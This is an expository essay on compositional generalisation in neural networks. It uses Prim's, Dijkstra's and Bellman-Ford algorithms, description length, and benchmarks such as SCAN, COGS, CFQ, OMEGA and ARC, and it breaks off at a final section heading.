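# Compositional generalisation, subroutine reuse and the distance between tasks

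## Tasks, subroutines and three graph algorithms

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by recombining parts learned on other problems. For example, someone who can read a bus timetable and add up minutes can plan a journey they have never made. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are learned from examples. It is harder to tell whether a network recombines what it has learned, because its scores on familiar examples can look the same whether it reuses what it learned on one problem for the next or learns each problem separately.

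The distance between tasks is a related subject. If two tasks share parts, learning one should help with the other, and a good measure of distance would predict how much. This distance need not be the same in both directions. Textbook algorithms are convenient for studying both subjects because their parts are written out and easy to compare.

### Tasks and training

A task is a mapping from inputs to desired outputs, such as from lists of numbers to the same lists in sorted order. Nobody can write out the whole mapping, so in practice a dataset or a distribution of examples stands in for it. The definition doesn't specify how to compute the output, so selection sort and merge sort perform the same task even though they work differently.

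A subroutine is a procedure with defined inputs and outputs that more than one larger procedure can call. One example is finding the smallest number in a list. Selection sort calls this subroutine repeatedly to move the smallest remaining number to the end of a sorted list, and two of the three graph algorithms below also use it. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) divides the subroutines of common algorithms into comparisons, arithmetic, and pointer manipulation, which means using numbers to keep track of places in memory. A decomposition describes the solution of a task as subroutines and the connections between them. Composition feeds the output of one subroutine into another to do something neither does alone. Reuse means that one learned mechanism serves several tasks, or several places in one task, instead of separate copies.

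Training adjusts a network's parameters (the values inside it) in small steps to bring its outputs on the examples closer to the wanted ones. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters that earlier training produced and continues adjusting them on a new task. A stricter variant freezes some of the old parameters and trains only the rest. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at the same time, so the shared parameters have to work for all of them. Fine-tuning doesn't have this constraint, so the parameters can drift away from values that suit the old task.

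Transfer is the change in performance on a target task caused by earlier training on a source task, and it can be negative. Measuring it requires a second network that learned the target task without the earlier training.

A test is out of distribution when its examples differ from the training examples in a stated way, such as in length or the combination of parts. Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, trained networks on graphs with 20 vertices and tested them on graphs with 20, 50 and 100. Only the last two sizes are out of distribution. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, to sort lists of up to eight numbers. It did reasonably well on new lists of eight, which alone would have suggested that it had learned to sort, but it got fewer than one in ten right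 at a hundred numbers.

### Description length

Several ways of comparing tasks count bits. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. An object can have descriptions of different lengths, and its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

The Python program `print("01" * 500000)` prints a string of a million characters that repeats "01" half a million times. The program is 20 characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. For a string of a million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits, so the shortest description is in effect the string itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ binary programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves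 more than 20 bits.

The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x as input. If x is the string of coin tosses and y is x with every zero and one swapped, then K(y) is about a million bits, but K(y | x) is tiny, since "swap every digit" is a short program. The measure is not symmetric. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2018) gives the extreme case, in which y is the empty string. A very short program can delete x, so K(y | x) is small whatever x is, while K(x | y) equals K(x) because an empty input doesn't help to produce x.

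All of this depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. The argument, which Chater and Vitányi tell with C++ and Java, goes through a translator. Suppose that a C++ program of length c₁ can translate any Java program into C++. Then the translator followed by the shortest Java program for x is a way of producing x in C++, if a roundabout one, and so

K_C++(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c₁.

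A translator in the other direction, of length c₂, gives the same inequality with the languages swapped. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of c₁ and c₂, and this bound is the same for every x. This result is the invariance theorem.

The constant can be large, however. Somebody could design a version of Python with a one-character command that prints one particular string of a million coin tosses. The string would then have a complexity of a few bits in that language. The theorem would still hold, but only with a constant of about a million bits between the two versions. A fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may be larger than anything one wants to measure in a graph algorithm, which fits into a few hundred characters. Also, no program can compute K for every string, so in practice people have to use upper bounds from the short programs they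 can find.

### Prim, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford

A graph is a set of vertices with edges between them, like towns and the roads that join them. Here every edge has a weight, such as a length or a price. If cable has to be laid along the roads to connect every town, the set of roads with the lowest total cost is a minimum spanning tree. The quickest routes from one depot to each town are shortest paths, and together these also form a tree. Prim's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, while Dijkstra's algorithm and the Bellman-Ford algorithm both find shortest paths.

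Vojtěch Jarník published what is now called Prim's algorithm in 1930, and Robert Prim rediscovered it in 1957. Dijkstra (1959) rediscovered it again and published it with his own shortest-path algorithm in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*. The two algorithms are similar enough that one listing covers both. It uses a priority queue, a container from which one can always remove the item with the smallest key. The weight of the edge between u and v is w(u, v), the starting vertex is s, and pred[v] is the vertex from which the tree reaches v.

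```
PRIM or DIJKSTRA (graph, s)
  for every vertex v:  key[v] = infinity,  pred[v] = none
  key[s] = 0
  put every vertex into a priority queue Q
  while Q is not empty:
      u = remove the vertex with the smallest key from Q
      for every neighbour v of u that is still in Q:
          new = w(u, v)             <- Prim
          new = key[u] + w(u, v)    <- Dijkstra
          if new < key[v]:  key[v] = new,  pred[v] = u
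```

Prim's key is the weight of the lightest edge that joins v to the tree built so far. Dijkstra's key is the length of the shortest known path from s to v. The last lines compute a new key and keep it if it is smaller, a step that textbooks call relaxing an edge.

Both algorithms are greedy, meaning they never undo a choice, but they are correct for different reasons. For Prim's algorithm, suppose a spanning tree omits the lightest edge leading out of the part built so far. Adding that edge creates a loop, which must contain another edge leading out of the same part that is at least as heavy. Replacing that other edge with the lightest one gives a spanning tree that is no heavier, so taking the lightest edge is always safe. In Dijkstra's algorithm, any other route to the vertex with the smallest key must pass through another vertex still in the queue, whose key is no smaller. If no edge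 has a negative weight, the rest of that route cannot make it shorter.

Bellman-Ford has Dijkstra's key and no priority queue:

```
BELLMAN-FORD (graph, s)
  for every vertex v:  key[v] = infinity,  pred[v] = none
  key[s] = 0
  repeat (number of vertices - 1) times:
      for every edge from u to v:
          new = key[u] + w(u, v)
          if new < key[v]:  key[v] = new,  pred[v] = u
```

After the first sweep, the key is correct for every vertex whose shortest path has one edge, after the second for those with at most two edges, and so on. A shortest path never needs to visit a vertex twice, so with V vertices it has at most V − 1 edges, and V − 1 sweeps are enough. Bellman-Ford is slower than Dijkstra in the worst case. *Shortest Paths*, a set of lecture slides (Sedgewick and Wayne, 2025), gives worst-case times for E edges that grow as E × V for Bellman-Ford and as E × log V for Dijkstra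 with an ordinary priority queue.

### One graph, two trees

An example graph has four vertices, A, B, C and D, and five edges: A–B with weight 4, A–C with 5, A–D with 6, B–C with 2 and C–D with 3. Both greedy algorithms start from A.

| Vertex removed | Prim's keys afterwards | Dijkstra's keys afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 4, C 5, D 6 | B 4, C 5, D 6 |
| B | C 2, D 6 | C 5, D 6 |
| C | D 3 | D 6 |
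| D | none left | none left |

The two runs remove the vertices in the same order but end with different trees. Prim replaces the key of C when it reaches B, because the edge B–C weighs only 2, and replaces the key of D when it reaches C, because the edge C–D weighs only 3. Its tree is the chain A–B–C–D, with a total weight of 9. Dijkstra keeps the direct edges from A to C and D, because going to C through B would give a distance of 4 + 2 = 6 instead of 5, and going to D through C would give 8 instead of 6. Its tree is a star with A in the middle and a total weight of 15. The trees share only the edge A–B. The chain has the lower total weight, but D is 9 away from A along it, compared with 6 in the star.

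Starting from D, Prim's algorithm builds the same chain again, but Dijkstra's now keeps the edges D–C, C–B and D–A. In general, a connected graph whose edge weights are all different has exactly one minimum spanning tree, whereas its shortest-path tree depends on the starting vertex.

Dijkstra's algorithm would give the same result on this graph without the condition "still in Q", since a vertex that has left the queue already has its final distance. Prim's algorithm would fail without it. After removing C, it would compare the edge back to B, which weighs 2, with B's key of 4, and record C as the predecessor of B. But B is already the predecessor of C, so the two would point to each other and A would no longer be connected to the tree. Many textbooks print Dijkstra's algorithm without the condition, and turning that version into Prim's takes two changes.

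Bellman-Ford, run from A, ends with exactly Dijkstra's keys and Dijkstra's tree. It works harder for them. Three sweeps over five edges, each in both directions, make 30 relaxations, against Dijkstra's five. (A version that stops after a sweep without changes needs 20.)

Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford can give different answers when weights are negative. Suppose a directed graph has edges A→B with weight 2, A→C with weight 3 and C→B with weight −2. Starting from A, Dijkstra's algorithm removes B from the queue with a key of 2 and never returns to it, so it misses the path through C, which has length 1. Bellman-Ford finds this shorter path. It handles negative weights unless a loop has a negative total, because going round such a loop again would always shorten the path. Johnson's algorithm, from 1977, uses both algorithms as subroutines. It first runs Bellman-Ford to change the weights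 so that none is negative and the shortest paths stay the same, then runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the result.

### Which pair is closer?

Textbooks support grouping Dijkstra's algorithm with either Prim's or Bellman-Ford. Sedgewick and Wayne call Prim and Dijkstra "essentially the same algorithm", since each repeatedly picks the closest vertex and only the meaning of "closest" changes. On the next slide, they present Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra as variations on relaxation. Xhonneux and colleagues class Prim and Dijkstra together as sequential algorithms with a queue, and Bellman-Ford separately as a parallel algorithm that updates along all edges, although their relaxation code for Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford is identical.

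The case for Prim rests on the shared loop, and it is weaker than the listings make it look. Erickson's *Shortest Paths* (2016) starts from one generic procedure, which keeps a "bag" of vertices, takes one out, relaxes its edges, and puts back every vertex whose key has improved. With a priority queue as the bag, this is a version of Dijkstra that also handles negative weights correctly, though it may then take exponential time. With a first-in, first-out queue, it is equivalent to Bellman-Ford. On this account, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford differ in a single data structure, but the likeness was not obvious. Bellman's own formulation was essentially the one with sweeps, and the computer scientist Robert Tarjan recognised the equivalence only in the early 1980s. Erickson also warns that minimum spanning trees and shortest-path trees are "very different creatures".

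Whether Dijkstra is closer to Prim or to Bellman-Ford depends on how distance is measured. If only inputs and outputs count, and no weight is negative, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford perform the same task, so the distance between them is zero. If the measure is how much code remains to be written, Dijkstra is close to Prim, because someone who has written Dijkstra needs to write very little more to get Prim. We could compare K(Dijkstra | Prim) with K(Dijkstra | Bellman-Ford), but these programs are so short that the result may depend on whether the language has a built-in priority queue.

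## What compositional generalisation is and how it is tested

Dijkstra's algorithm shares its loop with Prim's algorithm and its key with Bellman-Ford. Suppose a network has learned to run Prim and Bellman-Ford but has never seen an example of Dijkstra's algorithm. If it runs Dijkstra's algorithm correctly when given an instruction that names Prim's loop and Bellman-Ford's key, it has generalised compositionally.

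The definition requires that every part occurs in training and that the tested combination does not. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write this with sets. P is a set of parts, R is a set of rules for joining them, and C is a set of combinations, each made of some parts and a rule. A test then has to satisfy

P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train, C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.

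The first two conditions exclude tests that require learning a new part or a new rule. For example, a person who understands "twice" still cannot "dax twice" without knowing what "dax" means. The third condition excludes ordinary interpolation, in which training and test examples come from the same distribution and a new example usually resembles many old ones.

Length generalisation is harder to separate from compositional generalisation, because a longer example is often a new combination of old parts. But a network can also fail on long examples for reasons unrelated to combining parts, such as ending its output too early, so these failures are harder to interpret.

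### Systematicity

The idea comes from a criticism of neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand others. They called this systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If people memorised whole sentences, they could understand one of these without the other, and they could not understand new sentences. People do understand new sentences, so they must work out the meanings from parts and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks, which learn associations, could not explain this.

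In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argue that any network that gets new sentences right must have recombined something, because a system that had only memorised whole sentences would fail on every new one. They think the more interesting question is whether the network uses the parts and rules that people have in mind.

They also divide compositionality into five abilities that researchers can test separately:

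- **Systematicity** is the recombination of known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".
- **Productivity** is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training.
- **Substitutivity** means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the result unchanged.
- **Localism** means working out the smaller pieces first, as when one replaces 2 + 3 with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3).
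- **Overgeneralisation** means applying a rule even to exceptions, like a child who says "goed". Hupkes and colleagues count this error as evidence that the learner has a rule.

Most benchmarks test only the first two.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Researchers usually build a test by writing a small grammar that generates inputs and their correct outputs. They then divide the examples so that some combinations occur only in the test set.

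Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested compositional generalisation with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for an imaginary agent. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained many recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

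| Training set | Test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "turn left" alone, other commands in full | "turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, other commands in full | "jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

The random division mostly tests interpolation. For example, the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but each half of it appeared 83 times in the training set. The length test measures both whether a network produces the right actions and whether it stops at the right point. When Lake and Baroni prevented the best network from stopping before it reached the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, which means that much of the failure came from stopping too early.

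The "jump" test is closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks had been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and many times on "jump" alone, but they could not do "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the outputs for commands like "walk left", so the networks had already been trained on it inside longer sequences. Adding 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" would not need these extra examples. One network that did well on "turn left" still got "jump right and turn left" wrong, although it got "jump right and turn left twice" right.

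Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. Their networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas. One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", with the formula

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the star stands for "the". The agent is whoever does the eating, and the theme is the food. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but one test sentence is "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the theme. There are 21 kinds of gap like this between the training and test sentences. Transformers and recurrent networks got 96–99% of ordinary new sentences right, but only 16–35% of the sentences that tested these gaps.

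New structures were harder than familiar words in new places. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a model can handle the hedgehog example by learning a fixed template and putting a different noun into it. Such a template doesn't help with "The cake on the table burned" if the model has only seen phrases like "on the table" after objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate".

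*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score for the gap between training and test data, which earlier tests had picked by hand. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a database query that answers it. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, is paired with `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

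They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In a simplified example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every verb, name and question pattern is equally common in both sets, but the verbs have changed places. A good split has similar frequencies of atoms and different frequencies of compounds. If item k has frequency pₖ in training and qₖ in the test, the divergence is

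D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

D is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. In the example, D is 0 for the atoms, and it is 1 for the compounds if we count only pairs of question pattern and verb as compounds.

Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and to 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up half of the test set but 1% of the training set adds 0.34 to the sum with α = 0.1, but only 0.07 with α = 0.5. If it made up half of both sets, it would add 0.5 with either value.

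A search program then looked for splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest possible compound divergence, which came to about 0.7. Because this is less than 1, some compounds occur on both sides of a split, which makes CFQ's condition looser than Fu and Liu's. Three kinds of network still scored only 15–19% on these splits, compared with 97–99% on random ones. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length for only 11–22%.

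### What newer models score

Pretrained language models have since closed most of the gap on CFQ and COGS, but not on SCAN's length test. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and in some runs added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The models scored 81–84% on COGS and averaged 79–84% on CFQ's hard splits. On SCAN, they scored 69–79% on the "turn left" test but only 12–23% on the length test, which is no real improvement on the recurrent networks of 2017. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many specialised methods reach nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but they need either extra training data or unusual network designs that nobody has shown to work at scale.

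It is unclear how much these scores reveal about composition. SCAN has only a few verbs, which gives a network little evidence that verbs are interchangeable. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment that added more verbs, after which transformers almost solved the "jump" test. The early failure therefore came partly from the dataset. *ReCOGS* (2023) similarly reports that accuracy on COGS depends heavily on incidental details of how the dataset writes its formulas. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a network can also do well on SCAN without generalising in any strong sense. Benchmarks also rank the same models in different orders, so they probably do not all measure the same ability.

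*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test that uses mathematics problems generated from 40 templates, each of which calls for one method. Some of its tests use harder problems of a familiar type (exploratory generalisation), and others use problems on which the familiar method fails (transformative generalisation). In the compositional tests, a model trains on two skills separately and is then tested on problems that need both.

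One test problem combines two skills, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training often raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the separate skills to more than 69%, but its accuracy rose little on most combinations and not at all on this one. The two largest gains on combinations were 7.5 and 15 percentage points.

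Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on problems of increasing difficulty, and accuracy fell to almost zero on the hardest. But each problem came from a single template, so the test did not measure how well the models combine skills. The leading models of late 2026 are also far better at mathematics than these four.

### Combining pieces of programs

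In program synthesis, a network writes a program that meets a specification. *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022) defines seven ways in which test programs can differ from training programs. It applies these to an extended version of SCAN, treating the sequence of actions as the program. In the table, A and B are groups of related operations.

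| What changes | Training | Test | Plain transformer | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | 1–6 parts | 7–10 parts | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| Other lengths | Exactly 6 parts | 1–10 parts, except 6 | 36.3% | 41.2% |
| Parts joined for the first time | 1 part | 2–6 parts | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Groups mixed | A with A, B with B | A with B | 10.5% | 74.4% |
| Order switched | A before B | B before A | 4.6% | 17.5% |
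| New operation | The operation alone, others combined | Combinations that include it | 7.9% | 12.9% |
| Added use of an operation | Other uses, similar operations | The missing use | 41.7% | 65.5% |

The third row falls outside the definition, because no training example shows how to join two parts. The last row is borderline. The network has to infer what "around right" means from similar phrases such as "opposite left" and "opposite right", which could count as learning a new part by analogy.

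The variants mark where each part ends, and most also hide some or all of the finished parts while the network writes the next one. The score of 74.4% came from the variant that hides the most. Shi and colleagues suggest that mixing groups is easier for a network that can forget which group it has just used. Brief fine-tuning that included 20 examples from the test distribution also helped a great deal, raising the same variant's score on switched order from 17.5% to 66.8%. The network had apparently learned the operations but had also learned to keep them in their usual order. After this fine-tuning, however, the switched order was no longer new.

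*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) predicts the result of each step in a program before writing the code for that step. The specification is a set of example inputs and outputs. Suppose the input is the list [5, 3, −4] and the output is [9, 16, 25]. One network predicts a subgoal, such as [25, 9, 16], and a second network writes a line of code to reach it, which here squares every number. The system runs that line and repeats the process from the actual result. The next line sorts the list.

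They tested ExeDec on five of the seven kinds of change, in two settings: RobustFill, where programs edit text, and DeepCoder, where they process lists of integers. On average, ExeDec solved 44 percentage points more of the RobustFill problems than a plain transformer, and 18 points more of the DeepCoder problems. Its DeepCoder success rate was 4.4 times the transformer's, which implies roughly 23% against 5%. A version that worked step by step without predicting subgoals came within 7 points of ExeDec in RobustFill and 5 in DeepCoder, so most of the gain came from dividing the program into steps. The researchers had to supply that division, since both versions learned from programs already cut into correct steps.

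The same approach helped Google's large language model PaLM 2, whose prompts each contained four solved examples. In a version of DeepCoder written in ordinary Python, the model solved an average of 8.4 out of 200 problems with new combinations using this approach, and 3.2 when it wrote the whole program at once. When the problems were of the same kind as the examples, it solved 46 with the approach and 25 without it.

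### Can anyone know that a combination is new?

If a model was trained on much of the internet, it is usually impossible to show that a combination was absent from its training data. SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been online for years, so Llama and Qwen may have been trained on their test items. Fu and Liu require that no combination occurs in both training and test, but they can guarantee this only for the fine-tuning data.

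Shi and colleagues tried to test PaLM 2 on programs outside its training data by inventing a Python library and describing it in the prompt. No program that uses this library can have been in the training data. But squaring the numbers in a list and then sorting them is an ordinary exercise, so the training data probably included the same combination of operations under other names.

Another way is to train a network from scratch, as Han and Padó (2024) did with a small transformer in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*. The researchers then know everything the network was trained on, but the result may not hold for the large pretrained models that most people use.

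These doubts apply more to successes than to failures. A model may score 84% on COGS because it has seen similar sentences and formulas, but prior exposure cannot explain a score of 12% on SCAN's length test. OMEGA avoids part of the problem by comparing the same model before and after practice. Qwen had almost certainly seen common divisors of polynomials before, so the combination was not new to it. The comparison still shows that practising the two skills separately did not help with their combination, but this is a finding about transfer rather than about generalisation to new combinations.

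Even with complete control of the data, it can be unclear whether a test problem requires a new combination, because different programs can do the same thing. In DeepCoder, a program can double every number in a list by multiplying each by two with the Map operation or by adding the list to itself with ZipWith. In the test that mixes groups, Map is in the same group as sorting and ZipWith is in the other, so doubling a list and then sorting it is a new combination only if the program uses ZipWith. Shi and colleagues searched all programs up to a certain length and kept a test problem only if all its shortest solutions were new combinations. They could not rule out longer solutions made from familiar combinations.

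### The list of parts

Each of these tests depends on which parts the researchers chose to list, and the lists differ even for SCAN. Lake and Baroni held back single commands such as "jump" and "turn left". Keysers and colleagues counted the 38 rules of the grammar as atoms. Shi and colleagues cut commands only at "and" and "after", which makes "jump left twice" a single part, and they note that such conventions may vary with the programming language and the patterns under test. Training and test sets that share no combinations of parts from one list may share many combinations from another.

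The definition is empty unless the list of parts is restricted. Hupkes and colleagues point out that treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning is consistent with the principle of compositionality. Every new sentence would then be a new part, and no test could satisfy the definition. If the parts are letters instead, almost any new sentence is a new combination of old parts.

In OMEGA's polynomial problem, whether a model has failed to combine skills can depend on how the second skill is described. The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so a model that finds the real roots of both polynomials and compares them will miss it. If the second skill is factorising polynomials, the model has practised everything it needs. But the practice problem only requires finding real roots, and if that is the skill, the model hasn't practised everything it needs and its failure may not be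 a failure to combine.

What counts as a part also determines whether Dijkstra's algorithm tests compositional generalisation in a network that has learned Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford. If the parts are the loops and the keys, Dijkstra's algorithm is a new combination of familiar parts. If only inputs and outputs count, the network has already learned the task from Bellman-Ford, so there is nothing new to test. If each algorithm is one indivisible part, Dijkstra's algorithm is a new part, and failing to run it is not a failure of compositional generalisation.

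## The argument that general reasoning needs reusable parts

Much of the interest in compositional generalisation comes from an argument that no system can reason well about many kinds of problem without it. The argument has four steps:

1. Possible tasks vastly outnumber training examples.
2. Most tasks consist of parts from a much smaller stock.
3. A learner that stores the parts separately from their combinations needs data for the parts only.
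4. Broad competence from limited data therefore requires reuse.

### Counting tasks and parts

Suppose there are 20 parts, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, for example by sorting it or by doubling every number. A task applies five parts in a row, and parts can repeat, so there are 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible chains. Chains of ten number about 10 trillion. The number of different tasks is somewhat smaller, since sorting a list twice does the same as sorting it once. A learner that needs 100 examples of every chain of five needs 320 million examples, while one that needs only 100 examples of every part needs 2,000.

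Reusing parts also reduces description length. If a part takes 200 bits to write down, a chain of five takes 1,000. Storing all 20 parts takes 4,000 bits, but after that, specifying a chain of five takes only 5 × log₂ 20, or about 22 bits.

Favero notes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) that learning from inputs with many dimensions is generally intractable. Neural networks nevertheless learn from images and text, so this data must have some hidden structure. That structure could be reusable parts, but Favero also studies another candidate, locality, which means roughly that the output depends on small neighbourhoods of the input, such as patches of an image. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't by itself show that most tasks consist of reusable parts.

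Shi and colleagues' transformer almost always failed to join parts that it had seen only singly, so the claim that a learner needs data only for the parts is too strong. A learner also needs to see some combinations, though perhaps not many. The example has 400 ordered pairs of parts, and a chain of five parts contains four neighbouring pairs, so 100 well-chosen chains can show every pair once.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, found that a small number of training examples that combined skills had a large effect. They trained a language model on 4,000 instructions that each called for one skill. Adding 500 instructions that each called for two skills raised the model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions that GPT-4o grades, from −22.75 to 23.91. The grades reflect the general quality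 of the answers, so some of the gain may not come from combining skills.

Parts can also make a combination easier to learn. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), networks trained on toy tasks had to tell whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They learned a composite of four such tasks much faster when they also trained on the simpler ones than when they trained on the composite alone, although the paper calls the set-up "fairly contrived". According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a network made of separate modules can sometimes learn from a constant number of examples, however many inputs the task has. This works only if the modules match the parts of the task, so somebody has to know the parts or the network has to find them.

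Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow. They show that reuse is one way to get broad competence from limited data. To show that it is the only way, one would have to rule out the others.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill at any one task is a poor measure, he argues, because developers can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Let S be the shortest program that does well on a task's test situations, and S_train the shortest that does best on its training situations. Chollet defines how much generalisation the task demands as

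K(S | S_train) / K(S).

This is close to 0 if the training solution already works on the test and close to 1 if that solution doesn't help. Chollet divides it by the sum of what the system already knew about the solution and what it had to learn from experience, then averages over many tasks. A system with all 20 parts built in therefore gets no credit for them.

In the second step of the argument, Chollet uses reusable parts, which are not in the definition, to explain how efficient learning is possible. In talks since 2024, he has proposed a "kaleidoscope hypothesis", according to which the world looks endlessly varied but consists of a few elements that recur in different combinations.

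Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure this kind of efficiency. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need when they first play.

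Scores rose very quickly in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score of a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September, and Faisal gives those from December:

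| Model | Standard set-up | With stored reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning.

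Several of these systems work much as Chollet's account would predict. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files while they play. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for a game's state and rules.

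It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from reuse. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. Stored reasoning nearly doubled Gemini's score, and part of that gain may come from reusing reasoning from earlier levels on later ones. But stored reasoning also helps a model keep track of what it is doing, which would raise its score even if nothing carried over between levels.

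### Arora and Goyal on combinations of skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal apply similar reasoning to language models in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). According to the summary of their theory in *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), every text calls for a set of skills, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning, and a model must master all of them and their combination to understand the text.

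A thousand skills form about 8 trillion different sets of five. Ten trillion words of training text make 100 billion passages of 100 words each. Even if every passage called for a different set of five skills, almost 99% of the sets would never occur. A model that can handle most of the 8 trillion sets must therefore be able to handle sets it was not trained on.

The theory also predicts how this ability grows with model size. Suppose a model fails on 10% of passages that require k skills each. Two passages joined require up to 2k skills, and the model fails on at most 20% of these pairs. Measured trends suggest that a model ten times larger might fail on roughly half as many single passages, or 5%. It would then fail on at most 10% of the pairs, so it would handle 2k skills at least as well as the smaller model handles k.

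This calculation assumes that texts mix skills at random. Wei and colleagues instead describe a very uneven distribution, in which a few combinations are common and most are rare. Handling two passages side by side is also easier than feeding the result of one skill into another, so the theory may not apply to problems like OMEGA's. The theory also concerns what a model can do, not whether the network stores each skill only once.

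Berthon and colleagues tested whether a model can combine skills learned separately. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained new vocabulary items, each standing for one skill. One of their tasks transforms strings of digits. For example, ASC sorts the digits and ADD adds one to each, so ASC followed by ADD turns 4165 into 2567. Items from separate training runs worked together in one prompt, without any training on the combination. However, from the start, the training examples for each new item combined its skill with others that the model already had.

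### Library learning

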